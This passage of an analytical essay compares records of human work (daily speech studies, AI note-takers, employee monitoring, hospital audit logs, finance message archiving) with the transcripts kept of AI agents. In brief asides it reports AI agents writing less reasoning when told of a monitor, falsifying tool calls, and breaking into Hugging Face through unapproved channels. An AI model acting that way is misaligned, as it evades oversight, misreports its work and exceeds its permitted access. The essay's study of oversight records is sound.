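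They were partly arguing about different things. Belrose replied in the comments that the essay's case rests on white-box *optimization*. Training software adjusts a model's weights directly toward the behavior its developers want, whereas employers can only use pay, rules and persuasion. Adjusting the weights could work even if nobody understood the resulting model. Another commenter, Sam Marks, agreed that white-box access is a real advantage over dealing with people, but doubted that it would be enough for systems much smarter than humans whose activities are hard to monitor.

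Recording a system requires only that someone can copy its state, which is possible with AI. That is less than either side was arguing about. Byrnes's objection doesn't change this, because the operator could reproduce every number that led to the apple even though the apple might stay unexplained for decades. Belrose also listed ways developers can intervene while a model is reasoning, such as cutting it short, rolling it back to an earlier state or forcing it to explain itself in human language. Rolling it back holds up well. The forced explanation looks weaker after Mehta's experiments, in which models instructed to disclose hints also disclosed hints that weren't there.

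Byrnes also expects future AI to learn continuously, as brains do, so that reading the morning newspaper would leave it a slightly different system. Today's agents mostly run on fixed weights, so one copy of the weights is enough. If the weights changed during the day, the operator would also need copies saved during the day or an exact log of every change. For a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each, one copy takes 2 TB, and eight hourly copies would take 16 TB and cost $320 a month to keep. That is affordable for one agent, but a company running 100,000 separately learning agents would pay $32 million a month to keep a single day's copies, and would probably start deleting them.

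None of this helps the lamp shop, which doesn't have the model's weights. If the model makes a decision without writing anything, the shop has an exact record of what the model was given and what it did. Its record is less complete when the clerk makes the same decision. The shop can ask the clerk why, but the clerk may well give the wrong reason.

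## Human conversation and work away from computers

Most conversations at work and most manual tasks leave no record.

### How much people say

Psychologists estimate daily speech by giving volunteers a small recorder that switches on for short periods. *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007) used one with 396 university students in the United States and Mexico. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and the students couldn't tell when it was on. The researchers counted each student's own words and scaled the count to a 17-hour waking day. Women averaged 16,215 words a day and men 15,669. The standard deviations were 7,301 and 8,633 words, so plenty of students spoke about 50% more or 50% less than the average.

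Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025), in *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?*, repeated the study with 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in four countries. They pooled 631,030 clips from 22 separate samples. If a volunteer spoke $w$ words in $n$ clips of $t$ seconds each, the estimate for an adult's day is

$$W = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{3600}{t} \times 17.$$

Someone who spoke 3,200 words in 400 clips of 30 seconds would get 8 words a clip, 960 an hour and 16,320 a day.

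The new average was 12,792 words a day, with a standard deviation of 9,154. Adolescents and people over 65 lowered the average. Adults aged 25 to 64, the most likely to have jobs, averaged about 16,900. Estimates for individuals are unreliable because each is based on less than three hours of audio on average. They ranged from 62 words a day to 124,134, which would require talking at 122 words a minute for 17 hours without a break.

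People also seem to be talking less. In the interview *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), Mehl estimates that the number of words people speak per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. The daily average went from 16,632 words to 11,900, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*. The size of the drop is uncertain, since Tidwell and colleagues give a range of 25 to 652 words a year, and Mehl has no data after 2019. Mehl also notes that people may produce as many words as before if typed words count. If so, some of the lost talk has moved to email and chat, which leave a record.

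None of these figures measures talk at work very well. Tidwell and colleagues explain that legal and ethical limits on wearing the recorder there left workplace conversations heavily underrepresented. At the overall average rate, a person would say

$$\frac{12{,}792}{17} \times 8 \approx 6{,}000 \text{ words}$$

in an eight-hour shift. A salesperson probably says far more and a night guard far less.

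Even the researchers, whose volunteers had agreed to be recorded, kept very little of what those volunteers said. Thirty seconds in every 12.5 minutes is 4% of the time. *Conversational Time Travel*, a 2018 study with the same kind of recorder, gives 2.5% as an example and describes the low share as a privacy safeguard. In *Grandchild contact and grandparents’ positive and negative emotions in daily life*, the transcribers left out everything the other person said, for ethical reasons, and participants could delete clips they considered private.

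### Meetings and AI note-takers

Companies are more likely to record meetings than any other kind of office talk. Knowledge workers spend roughly 11 to 15 hours a week in meetings, according to London Loves Business' *Lean teams, long meetings* (2026). This range is only a rough guide, because the article promotes a note-taking tool and repeats other people's estimates.

Many of these meetings are calls that someone starts without scheduling them. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that 57% of meetings in its workplace software had no calendar invitation. Its note on methods gives the figure as 60% and says it covers only the fifth of users with the most meetings, outside the European Union. In 2022, Microsoft's *Hybrid meetings just got easier* put the share of unscheduled calls at 64%. All three figures are over half, and many AI note-takers can miss these calls because they find meetings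 to join by reading the user's calendar.

An AI note-taker is software that transcribes and summarizes conversations. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* describes a survey of 500 American workers that a law firm commissioned in July 2026. In that survey, 33.4% said a note-taker had been present in their meetings, and another 22.4% couldn't say whether anyone had recorded them. Regular use is less common. In an October 2025 survey by Software Finder, 19% of workers said they often used AI to produce meeting notes. The share was 26% among hybrid workers and 13% among in-person workers.

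Both surveys count workers. The share of meetings is probably lower than a third, since someone who met a note-taker once counts the same as someone who meets one every day. For a rough estimate of coverage, suppose that half of a worker's 6,000 words fall in meetings and calls, and that note-takers record one in five of those. Then the record contains

$$6{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 600 \text{ words},$$

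or 10% of what the person said at work, and about 5% of what they said that day. Both assumptions are guesses, and generous ones for most jobs. The lamp shop's clerk may go weeks without a meeting. When one AI agent asks another about the refund policy, by contrast, the whole exchange passes through a harness that can store it.

Transcripts can also contain errors. Supernormal, which sells meeting software, reports an average meeting length of 47 minutes in *State of Meetings 2026*, or about 7,000 words at 150 words a minute. In a study cited by London Loves Business, the best transcription service got 8.9% of words wrong, which would mean more than 600 errors in such a meeting. Professional human transcribers did only slightly better, at 7.6%.

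Summaries lose more. The same article cites research in which up to 37% of AI-written meeting summaries contained invented content, depending on the model. In the Software Finder survey, 41% of workers who skipped meetings and relied on the notes said they had missed important context that the software didn't pick up (Fortune, 2025). If the company keeps only the summary, nobody can later check what people said.

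### What it would cost to store everything

Speech takes up almost no space as text. Counting six characters a word, including the space, 13,000 words come to

$$13{,}000 \times 6 = 78{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 80 KB. Sound takes more. At 16,000 bits a second, which is enough for intelligible speech, 16 waking hours come to

$$\frac{16 \times 3{,}600 \times 16{,}000}{8} = 115{,}200{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

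or about 115 MB. An eight-hour shift of modest-quality video at a million bits a second comes to

$$\frac{8 \times 3{,}600 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{8} = 3{,}600{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or 3.6 GB. That is a thousandth of the 3.6 TB that the clerk's senses could pick up over the same shift.

The costs below use the earlier price of $20 a month per terabyte.

| What someone stores for one person | Per day | After a year | Monthly cost after a year |
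|---|---|---|---|
| Text of everything the person says | 80 KB | 29 MB | Less than a cent |
| Sound, all waking hours | 115 MB | 42 GB | 84 cents |
| Video of every shift (250 days) | 3.6 GB | 900 GB | $18 |

Transcribing the sound would cost more than storing it. At an assumed half a cent a minute, transcribing all 16 hours would cost $4.80 a day, and much less if the software skipped the silences. A shop that pays a clerk for eight hours could afford all of this, so cost isn't why employers don't record everything.

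### Why so little is recorded

The law is one reason these conversations go unrecorded. Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI Note-taking* explains that US federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, but some states, including California and Massachusetts, require everyone's consent. Even under the federal rule, the shop couldn't hide a microphone by the coffee machine to record a private conversation between the clerk and her colleague unless one of them agreed, because the shop isn't a participant. It could ask for that agreement in their contracts, but in California it would also need the consent of any customers whose private conversations it recorded. German criminal law is stricter still, with up to three years in prison for recording someone else's private speech without permission.

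People often ignore these rules or don't know them. Only 35% of the workers in the July survey already knew that some states require everyone's consent. Of the 167 whose meetings had included a note-taker, about 35% said someone always asked them first. A class action accuses Otter.ai, which makes a popular note-taker, of recording meetings without everyone's consent. The company denies this, and the case was still pending when KEYT published the survey.

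Employers have their own reasons not to record conversations. Legal 500's *Before You Hit "Record"* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman whose New Jersey employer fired her on a video call. According to her complaint, the managers kept talking after she left, and one hoped to replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". Someone had forgotten to turn off the note-taker, which automatically emailed her a link to the transcript. She sued for sex discrimination. Her allegations are unproven, but the case shows how a recording can bring evidence of a bad motive to court, which Kleinberg and colleagues wrote rarely happens.

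Lawyers' usual advice would prevent that kind of record. Mondaq recommends disabling AI note-takers in conversations with lawyers, and suggests restricting them in workplace investigations, sensitive personnel discussions and confidential board meetings. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes the head of a human resources training company who thinks businesses shouldn't use note-takers at all. The article also reports worries that the makers may build voiceprints (profiles that identify people by their voices) or train AI models on confidential transcripts.

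So the gaps in the record of human talk aren't random. A company that follows this advice will have transcripts of its weekly status updates but not of the meeting where it decided whom to fire. A record of ten percent of the words spoken could contain much less than ten percent of what an investigator would want.

Workers can also refuse monitoring. In Germany, a company with a works council, an elected body that represents its staff, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behavior or performance. Elsewhere, workers' ability to refuse depends on how much power they have. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects many employers never to adopt intense monitoring, in some cases because their workers have enough market or union power to resist it.

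Video calls are easier to record than conversations in person because the call software already receives everyone's audio, often on a separate channel for each person. A corridor has no microphone, and one on the ceiling would pick up overlapping voices and the air conditioning. A review of speech recognition in medicine, cited by London Loves Business, found error rates below 9% for controlled dictation and above 50% for real conversations with several speakers.

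Finally, being recorded may change how people talk and work. The Economist's *You’re not sending an e-mail. You’re training a model* observes that note-takers turn offhand remarks into permanent records, and people who know this may save such remarks for the corridor. Stanley points to a Chinese factory studied in Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). Bernstein had curtains put up to hide some of the production lines from managers, and output rose by 10–15%. The workers knew quicker methods than the official ones but had been hiding them whenever a manager could see. A camera on the open factory floor would have recorded the official methods and missed the quicker ones.

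By contrast, participants in *Social Reminiscence in Older Adults' Everyday Conversations* each carried a phone that recorded 288 clips over four days, and they reported afterwards that it hadn't affected how they spoke. But they were judging their own behavior, and the listeners were researchers with no power over them, whereas factory workers had to worry about their bosses. People probably adjust more to whoever might be listening than to the microphone itself. OpenAI's agents behaved somewhat similarly, writing less reasoning when told about a monitor.

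### Work that software can't see

Plenty of work involves no computer and little talk. For example, a shop that refunds a customer for a damaged lamp may have a record that a packer scanned the box at 9:14, but no record of how much padding went into it. Too little padding may be the reason for the refund. A camera over the packing table could have shown this, and some employers install one.

When an employer measures work only by computer activity, work done away from the computer can look like idleness. Stanley describes social workers, therapists and hospice chaplains whose employers counted them as not working when they were away from their keyboards, although talking to people is a vital part of their jobs. The examples come from a 2022 *New York Times* investigation by Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram, *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*. Some of the social workers were counseling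 patients in drug treatment facilities while software marked them as idle.

The chaplains' case was slightly different because their employer did count work away from the keyboard, by awarding points for it. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, and a phone call to grieving relatives a quarter of a point. If the chaplains reported every visit, the points system covered them all, but it did not record what happened during any of them. In the terms Nian and colleagues use for agent logs, the share of actions on file could be 100% while the share of necessary details stays close to zero.

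Office work has the same problem on a smaller scale. The *Times* also interviewed a finance executive whose employer tracked her through her computer. Working out figures on paper, reading printouts and thinking didn't register, and she had to get approval to have them counted as "manual time". Some of her mentoring of staff left no digital trace either.

An AI agent does almost no work away from computers, because it can act only through tool calls, but it can depend on people who do. If the shop's agent asks a warehouse worker to inspect the returned lamp, the agent's transcript will contain whatever the worker types back. The worker might type "Base cracked, looks like shipping damage" after a careful inspection or after a glance from across the room, and a complete log of the agent would be the same in both cases.

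### People who tried to record everything

A few people have voluntarily kept the kind of record that employers can't get. The best known is Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, who began scanning his papers in 1998. His project, MyLifeBits, grew to include his photographs, emails, phone calls, every web page he visited and his location. He also wore the SenseCam, a camera that took a picture whenever its sensors detected a change, such as in the light level when he walked into another room.

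In *A Digital Life* (2007), Bell and his colleague Jim Gemmell reported that the archive held more than 300,000 records and took up about 150 GB. Storing it would cost $3 a month at the price used above. It covered material that was already digital or on paper best. Occasional still pictures could show whom Bell had met, but not what they said to each other. By 2016 he had stopped wearing the equipment, and he told an interviewer that it hadn't brought much value to his life.

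To study how his son learned to speak, Deb Roy, a researcher at MIT, fitted the family's house with 11 cameras and 14 microphones and ran them for most of the day for about three years. They recorded roughly 90,000 hours of video and 140,000 hours of sound, about 200 TB in all. This is probably the most complete record anyone has made of a family's talk at home. It doesn't cover what they said outside the house, and the family could switch off the recording in any room.

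Wearable AI recorders have made personal recording much easier. Bee, a $50 wristband, listens through the day and transcribes speech. Its maker, which Amazon agreed to buy in July 2025, said the device didn't keep the audio, so nobody could later check a doubtful sentence in the transcript against the original speech. The Limitless Pendant, a clip-on microphone for all-day use, went off sale in December 2025 when Meta bought the company behind it.

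The more successful devices record less. By early 2026, Plaud had sold about 1.5 million small recorders that the owner switches on for a particular conversation. That is about one for every 2,400 workers in the world, and many owners presumably use theirs only for meetings and interviews.

An audio-recording pendant worn by the clerk would have recorded her colleague saying that the policy covered breakage in transit. It would have missed the order page she was reading and the customer's email, though the shop already has those. Together, the pendant's transcript and the shop's records would come fairly close to an AI agent's context for that one refund. But the transcript would be in the clerk's personal account with the pendant's maker, so the shop would have to ask her for it.

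## What computers record of human work

The shop's own records of the lamp refund come from ordinary business software, which stores much the same information whether a clerk or an AI agent uses it. People who work at a screen all day therefore leave far more records than the clerk's conversation in the corridor suggests.

A bookkeeper who works from home and deals with colleagues only by email and chat gets everything she needs for a decision through her employer's laptop, and acts on it through the same laptop. If the employer recorded the screen and keyboard, it would have something close to a transcript of her work. The screen recording would contain what she could have read, much like an agent's context, and the keystrokes would contain what she wrote. Agents' records can also be incomplete, since AI companies delete many agents' logs within weeks and often give customers only a summary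 of the reasoning. On this view, how completely work can be recorded depends mostly on whether it is a desk job, and little on whether a person or an AI does it.

The objection is right about what can be recorded. But most employers probably store much less than a full screen recording, and working out what a person did from those records takes a good deal of guesswork.

### What each kind of trace contains

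| Kind of trace | What it could show about the refund | Level of detail | What someone has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, chats, documents | The clerk's reply, and the policy with its earlier versions | Every word, usually with a name and time | What she considered but didn't write |
| System events | Her account opened order A-1093 at 13:58 | One line per event | Whether she read the page, and why she opened it |
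| Keystrokes and screenshots | A sentence she typed and deleted, with the order page open | Every key, and a picture every few minutes | Which part of the screen she looked at |
| Location | Her badge opened the warehouse door at 13:40 | A door, or a few meters with GPS | What she did there |

Emails and documents are the easiest records to interpret because people wrote them for others to read. Records of code are even more precise. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, stores which lines a programmer changed, when, and under what name, along with the programmer's short description. But people mostly save finished work. A programmer who tries four solutions and throws away three may save only the fourth, whereas an agent's transcript would include every attempt.

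Computers log system events mainly for security. The logs show which account opened a file, but not whether the account's owner was at the keyboard.

Closer monitoring fills some of these gaps. *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists tools that employers use to monitor office workers, including cameras, microphones, wearable devices and software that captures screenshots, keystrokes and mouse movements. A keystroke log could show that the clerk typed "Unfortunately we can't" and then deleted it, which the email she sent would not show.

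Screenshots can miss a short task completely. If the software takes one every five minutes and the clerk spends 90 seconds on the refund, the chance that any picture shows it is

$$\frac{90}{300} = 30\%.$$

Continuous video would catch it every time, and the storage costs worked out earlier suggest that most employers could afford it.

### How many workers employers monitor

Surveys of firms make monitoring look almost universal. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked managers about 15 tools for "algorithmic management", software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm provided at least one. In the four European countries surveyed, the figure ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management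 reveals urgent need for worker protections*, an article by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD.

Even a firm with only a scheduling app would count as having a tool, because the OECD list includes software that draws up work schedules or assigns clients to workers. Only seven of the 15 tools monitor workers, and only one of those covers the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. In the United States, 76% of managers reported ten or more tools, so each of their firms must have at least two that monitor workers. European firms most often had three to five tools, which could include none that monitor workers.

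These percentages also count managers, each reporting on a whole firm. If a company with 100 employees tracks the location of its ten drivers and nobody else, its manager will truthfully report that the firm uses a monitoring tool, even though the tool covers only 10% of the staff.

Surveys of workers avoid this problem. Equitable Growth (2024), an American research organization, surveyed a representative sample of nearly 1,300 US workers and found that reports of automated monitoring were widespread at all levels of pay and education and across industries and occupations. Security Today's *Workplace surveillance harms mental health, safety* gives a figure of 68% of American workers and credits it to GAO. GAO's interviews with people from 11 organizations can't produce a national percentage, so the 68% presumably comes from one of the 122 studies that Security Today says GAO reviewed.

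Even if the 68% figure is right, it covers many kinds of monitoring. GAO's *Digital Surveillance* lists warehouse scanners and sensors that report a driver's speed and braking. The comparison with the bookkeeper depends on the share of employers that store their workers' screens or keystrokes, which is probably much lower.

Records created as a by-product of work are more common than deliberate monitoring. More than 90% of workers in the European Union use digital devices, according to *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, which draws on a 2024–2025 survey in all 27 member states. Nearly all of these workers could leave some digital trace without being deliberately monitored.

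### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told its staff about the Model Capability Initiative, software that comes close to the full recording the bookkeeper's employer would need. It logs keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and the menus employees use, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that it takes occasional screenshots and that Meta was installing it on US employees' computers.

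Meta wanted the data to train AI agents to use computers the way people do. Its ordinary policies already gave it access to activity on company devices, and it presumably had years of employees' emails, documents and code. It still told the BBC that its models needed "real examples" of how people use software. This is fairly good evidence that the usual records of office work don't contain the steps that led to the finished product, at least not in a usable form.

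The software may have recorded more than Meta announced. One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyze its log files and reported that they also contained code changes, websites visited, clipboard activity and the times the computer went to sleep and woke up. Meta disputed this but gave no detailed technical explanation, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*.

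After more than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the program, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption. Both concessions are reasonable, since people sometimes do private things at work, such as checking their bank balance. But an employee could also pause the recording before copying confidential files, whereas an AI agent normally has no way to pause the recording made by its harness.

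*Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company see sensitive data* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22 that Meta was suspending its program for tracking employees. A recording of everything on an employee's screen can include a medical appointment or a message from a spouse. An agent's transcript may contain customers' private information, but the agent has no personal appointments or messages of its own, so an employer has one less reason to stop recording it.

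### Hospital logs checked against observation

Hospital logs are a good test of how well system events match what people do, because they are detailed and researchers have compared them with independent observations. Since 2005, US rules have required healthcare organizations to record activity in systems that hold patient information. Nearly every American patient-record system now logs who opened which patient's record, when, and what they did in it.

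*Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) includes a sample log. A user named SMITHJANE edits a note at 13:04:35, saves it as a draft two seconds later and signs it five seconds after that. She opens another patient's summary at 13:05:32 and again at 13:13:32. The log shows nothing for her in the eight minutes between, when she may have been reading or may have gone to the patient's bedside.

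Researchers who want to know how long she worked on the computer need a rule for such gaps. Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU Using Audit-Logs and Screen Recordings*, count each gap in full up to a limit $\tau$ and treat the rest as idle time. If $t_i$ is the time of the $i$-th action, the estimate is

$$T = \sum_i \min(t_{i+1} - t_i,\ \tau).$$

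SMITHJANE's gaps are 2, 5, 50 and 480 seconds, about nine minutes in total. If each gap is capped at 30 seconds, the estimated working time is $2 + 5 + 30 + 30 = 67$ seconds. If the cap is five minutes, the estimate is $2 + 5 + 50 + 300 = 357$ seconds. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) found that researchers have used both limits and several in between.

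Epic, a large maker of electronic health record systems, stops counting time after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse activity, so a doctor who reads a long note without touching the mouse may appear to be doing nothing. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* used Epic's measure for 200,081 physicians.

Sinha and colleagues compared the logs with screen recordings of 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford, covering a total of 91 workdays across the clinicians. The time between login and logout matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98, and the two records agreed to within 15 minutes on 83.5% of the days. This isn't very surprising, because both show the same logins and logouts. Active use was much harder to estimate. With a one-minute limit, the logs gave a median of 10 minutes a day, while the recordings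 gave 47. The true figure is probably in between, because the researchers counted idle time in the recordings only if it lasted until the system locked the screen.

The researchers drew a random sample of 202 days from the logs, but screen recordings were still available for only 94 of them. The recordings were more detailed than the logs, but the hospital kept them for only 14 days. The researchers excluded three more days because their recordings were incomplete. A year of raw event logs for a whole institution can reach hundreds of gigabytes, according to Rule, Melnick and Apathy. At the price used earlier, storing 500 GB would cost $10 a month.

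Fewer researchers have checked the logs by watching clinicians and timing them. Only nine of the 85 studies in the earlier review by Rule and colleagues did so. Log-based estimates of the time clinicians spent in the record system per appointment ranged from 43% too high (4.3 minutes instead of 3.0) to 33% too low. Estimates of the length of the whole appointment were more accurate, with errors of 4%, 14% and 29% in three studies, probably because misreading a gap in the log matters less over a longer period.

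Another way to check usage figures is to have someone follow a script. *Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes ten scripted sessions that a research assistant completed in a test copy of a Toronto mental health hospital's system while a screen recorder ran. The usage figures from the system's maker differed from the assistant's measurements by 9% to 60%. One cause was that the system counted a patient as seen only if the physician took a certain action, such as completing a form.

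These errors matter less to an investigator, because most of them arise when someone calculates durations from a list of events, which isn't what the logs were for. For establishing who opened a patient's record and when, the log can be more complete than a human observer's notes. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers followed 101 clinic visits and noted the physician's login time in only 76 of them, while the log had every login. Where both had a time for the same event, the times differed by about a minute or less on average. The comparison has no figure for when the physician entered the room, presumably because entering a room creates no log entry.

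### The part of a shift that the log can't show

The more of a job that happens away from the computer, the more a perfect computer log would leave out. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, 2026) describes what a trained observer saw while following 20 emergency physicians for one shift each, 150 hours in total.

| Activity | Median share of the shift | What the record system can log |
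|---|---|---|
| Using the computer | 34.1% | Most actions in patient records |
| With patients | 26.9% | Only what someone enters |
| Talking with staff | 15.9% | Only what someone enters |
| On the phone | 9.5% | Only what someone enters |

So even a perfect log of the computer would cover only about a third of a typical shift. That share would be much higher for the bookkeeper and much lower for a cleaner. However, the physicians kept returning to the computer, and none stayed away for more than 20 minutes at a time. A log of their work would have many fairly short gaps, each with a known start and end time.

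The observer missed things too. When a physician saw a patient, the observer waited outside for privacy and counted the whole visit as patient care. The observer also went home when the shift ended, and so missed the additional time physicians spent in the record system, a median of 1.3 hours according to the logs.

The logs also omit some of the time doctors spend at the computer. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* reports that they can't measure time spent on the trackboard, a screen that lists all current patients and their test results. Earlier research found that the trackboard was the second-largest use of the record system during a shift. When a junior doctor writes a note and a senior doctor only signs it, the senior doctor's log may contain very little, even if the two discussed the patient at length.

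The logs also often lack detail about the information a worker viewed. Rule and colleagues point out that a log may show that a doctor opened a patient's record but not which note or test result appeared on the screen. If an AI agent looked up the same patient, its transcript would contain the exact text of each result. A hospital could sometimes recover that text from the patient's file, but it would still have to work out which parts the doctor had open.

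### Questions typed to AI assistants

People increasingly type questions that they used to ask a colleague or keep to themselves. Suppose the clerk is unsure about the refund policy and asks a chatbot, instead of a colleague, whether "damaged on arrival" includes breakage in the post. She then asks it for a polite refusal, but changes her mind a minute later and asks for a friendly approval. The email she sends shows only the approval, while the chat history also shows that she didn't know the rule and first meant to refuse.

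A worker's conversation with a chatbot is closer to a record of her thinking than most documents are, because she writes it while she is still deciding. It is more like the think-aloud reports that Ericsson and Simon defended than an explanation to a manager a week later. It also records what she read, since the chatbot's answers are stored next to her questions. But she writes to get a useful answer, so she has no reason to mention that she is tired and wants the customer to go away.

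About a third of EU workers use AI for their jobs, according to the same European survey that found more than 90% using digital devices. That share may include people who have barely tried a chatbot. Even for a regular user, the record is still small next to speech. If a worker types ten messages of 40 words each, the total is

$$10 \times 40 = 400 \text{ words},$$

or about 7% of the 6,000 words that the earlier estimate had a person say in an eight-hour shift. The message count and length are guesses, and a programmer who works with an AI agent might type several times as much.

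AI assistants also make some older kinds of records, such as emails, less informative. An investigator could once see irritation in a curt email, or tell from a clumsy explanation that the writer didn't understand the policy. If a clerk sends a draft that a model wrote, the investigator can learn little about her from its warm tone or its accurate summary of the policy. Her feelings and understanding may appear only in the prompt, so an employer that keeps emails but not prompts could know less about its staff than before.

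If she used the shop's business account, the shop can keep a copy of the prompt, but if she used a personal account on her phone, only she and the chatbot's provider have the conversation.

### Reconstructing a decision from scattered traces

Suppose a customer complains that the clerk plays favorites, and the manager wants to know why the clerk approved the lamp refund. In the order system, the account "jsmith" opened the order at 13:58. In the chat program, "Jane S." wrote "does it cover breakage?" at 13:59. The payment company lists an $80 refund at 14:02 from an account that all the clerks share. The policy is on an internal page that doesn't require a login, so there is no record of whether she opened it.

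The manager has to check whether both names belong to the same person, whether the clocks agree and whether the message was about this lamp. An AI agent's records may also be spread over several companies, but the shop's harness records the agent's steps in order in one transcript.

Matching everything correctly would give the manager a sequence of events, but not the reason for the refund. If the log shows the clerk opened the customer's earlier orders, she may have been checking for fraud, or curious because she recognized the name. Six studies in the first review by Rule and colleagues make this point about clinicians, and conclude that researchers need interviews or similar methods to find out why someone did what the log shows. The agent's stated reasons aren't fully reliable either, but they are usually recorded before anyone asks for them.

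Workers who know their activity is being counted also change the traces they leave. GAO describes workers under constant monitoring who perform meaningless tasks, such as jiggling a mouse, to meet arbitrary targets. The log then records the mouse movements accurately but gives a false picture of the work, much like the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls. But those agents had written out their plans, which a worker who buys a device to jiggle the mouse has no need to do.

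## Occupations in which people must be recorded

In some jobs, the law or the employer requires the work to be recorded as it happens, so a manager doesn't have to reconstruct a decision from scattered evidence.

Call center recordings probably come closest to being as complete as an AI agent's transcript. Nearly all the core work is conversation on a line that the company controls, so the phone system can record both sides of every call. Many companies record the worker's screen as well. If the lamp shop took complaints by phone, a recording would contain everything the customer and the clerk said to each other, but it might lack her colleague's advice if the clerk put the customer on hold to ask in person. Many call centers also pause the recording while a customer reads out card details, because the card industry's security rules forbid companies to store a card's security code after a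 payment goes through. Within the limits of privacy law, each company decides how long to keep its recordings and which supervisors can listen to them.

### Messages and calls in finance

American brokers must keep a copy of every written message they send or receive that relates to their "business as such". They must keep these copies for at least three years, and investment advisers must generally keep theirs for at least five, according to Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching*. The firm's compliance staff can read the messages, regulators can demand them, and an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to get them. Brokers generally don't have to record phone calls, although some firms that trade derivatives must.

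The European Union's rules cover more. Since January 2018, the MiFID II directive has required investment firms to record phone calls and electronic messages about clients' orders and the firm's own trades, even if no trade follows. Firms must keep these records for five years, or seven if the regulator asks, and clients can request copies. Written notes are enough for meetings in person, so an order a client places face to face may not be recorded word for word.

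The archives are enormous. In small, informal surveys by SIFMA, the American securities industry's main trade association, large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday, or about 7 billion a year. Suppose that each takes up 100 KB, including attachments, and that a firm keeps them for six years. The archive then holds

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 10^5 \times 6 = 4.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes},$$

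or 4,200 TB. At the price used earlier, storing it would cost $84,000 a month, or about $1 million a year. But SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports annual storage costs of up to $37 million at a single firm. Much of the difference is probably the work of collecting the messages, since firms used between three and more than 50 outside vendors to capture emails, texts and chats. SIFMA wants looser rules and has reason to emphasize the cost.

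### Business on private phones

Despite these rules, bankers and brokers did some of their business over WhatsApp and personal text messages, which their firms did not keep. Regulators call this "off-channel" communication. In one group of settlements, the firms admitted that employees had used personal texts to discuss the firms' business and the advice they gave (Insurance Journal, 2024).

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought its first such case in December 2021. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay $1.1 billion, and in August 2024 another 26 agreed to pay $393 million. Mondaq's *SEC Collects $390 Million In Latest Crackdown On 'Off-Channel' Communications* notes that senior executives were among those using the private channels. A final wave in January 2025 cost a dozen firms $63 million, according to The Daily Upside's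 *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?*

The SEC (2026) reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year, or about $24 million per action. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, more than 100 firms and other registered businesses were charged. Other regulators imposed separate fines.

These totals don't show what share of business messages went unrecorded. To find the missing messages, the SEC needed a second record, so it had firms collect texts from the personal phones of a sample of employees.

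Banning private messages doesn't make the record complete either. In March 2026, the brokerage Benjamin Edwards agreed to pay $750,000 to FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. The firm had banned business texting but had no procedure for checking whether employees obeyed. FINRA began its investigation after reviewing an arbitration in which the firm had handed over only some of the texts it was ordered to produce.

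According to Smarsh's *Regulatory Update*, the SEC also lost nearly a year of texts from the government phone of Gary Gensler, who led the agency during most of the crackdown, because of an automated policy that wasn't fully understood. Smarsh sells message-archiving software, so it has an interest in telling this story.

An AI agent can't leave its harness the way a human worker can switch to a personal phone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face opened channels that OpenAI hadn't approved, but they could post there only through tool calls, most of which were in OpenAI's transcripts.

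In April 2026, under new leadership, the SEC called the cases from this crackdown a misallocation of resources and said they had "identified no direct investor harm". But any evidence of harm might have been in the messages that the firms failed to keep. The agency had earlier said that preserved records are "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law.

The rules may soon get looser. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned a proposal to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on November 30 that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for investment advisers.

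SIFMA also wants to let firms discard internal messages between a licensed employee and one other person. If a trader privately asked a colleague whether a deal was allowed, the firm would no longer have to keep the question. SIFMA would exempt AI-generated meeting transcripts too.

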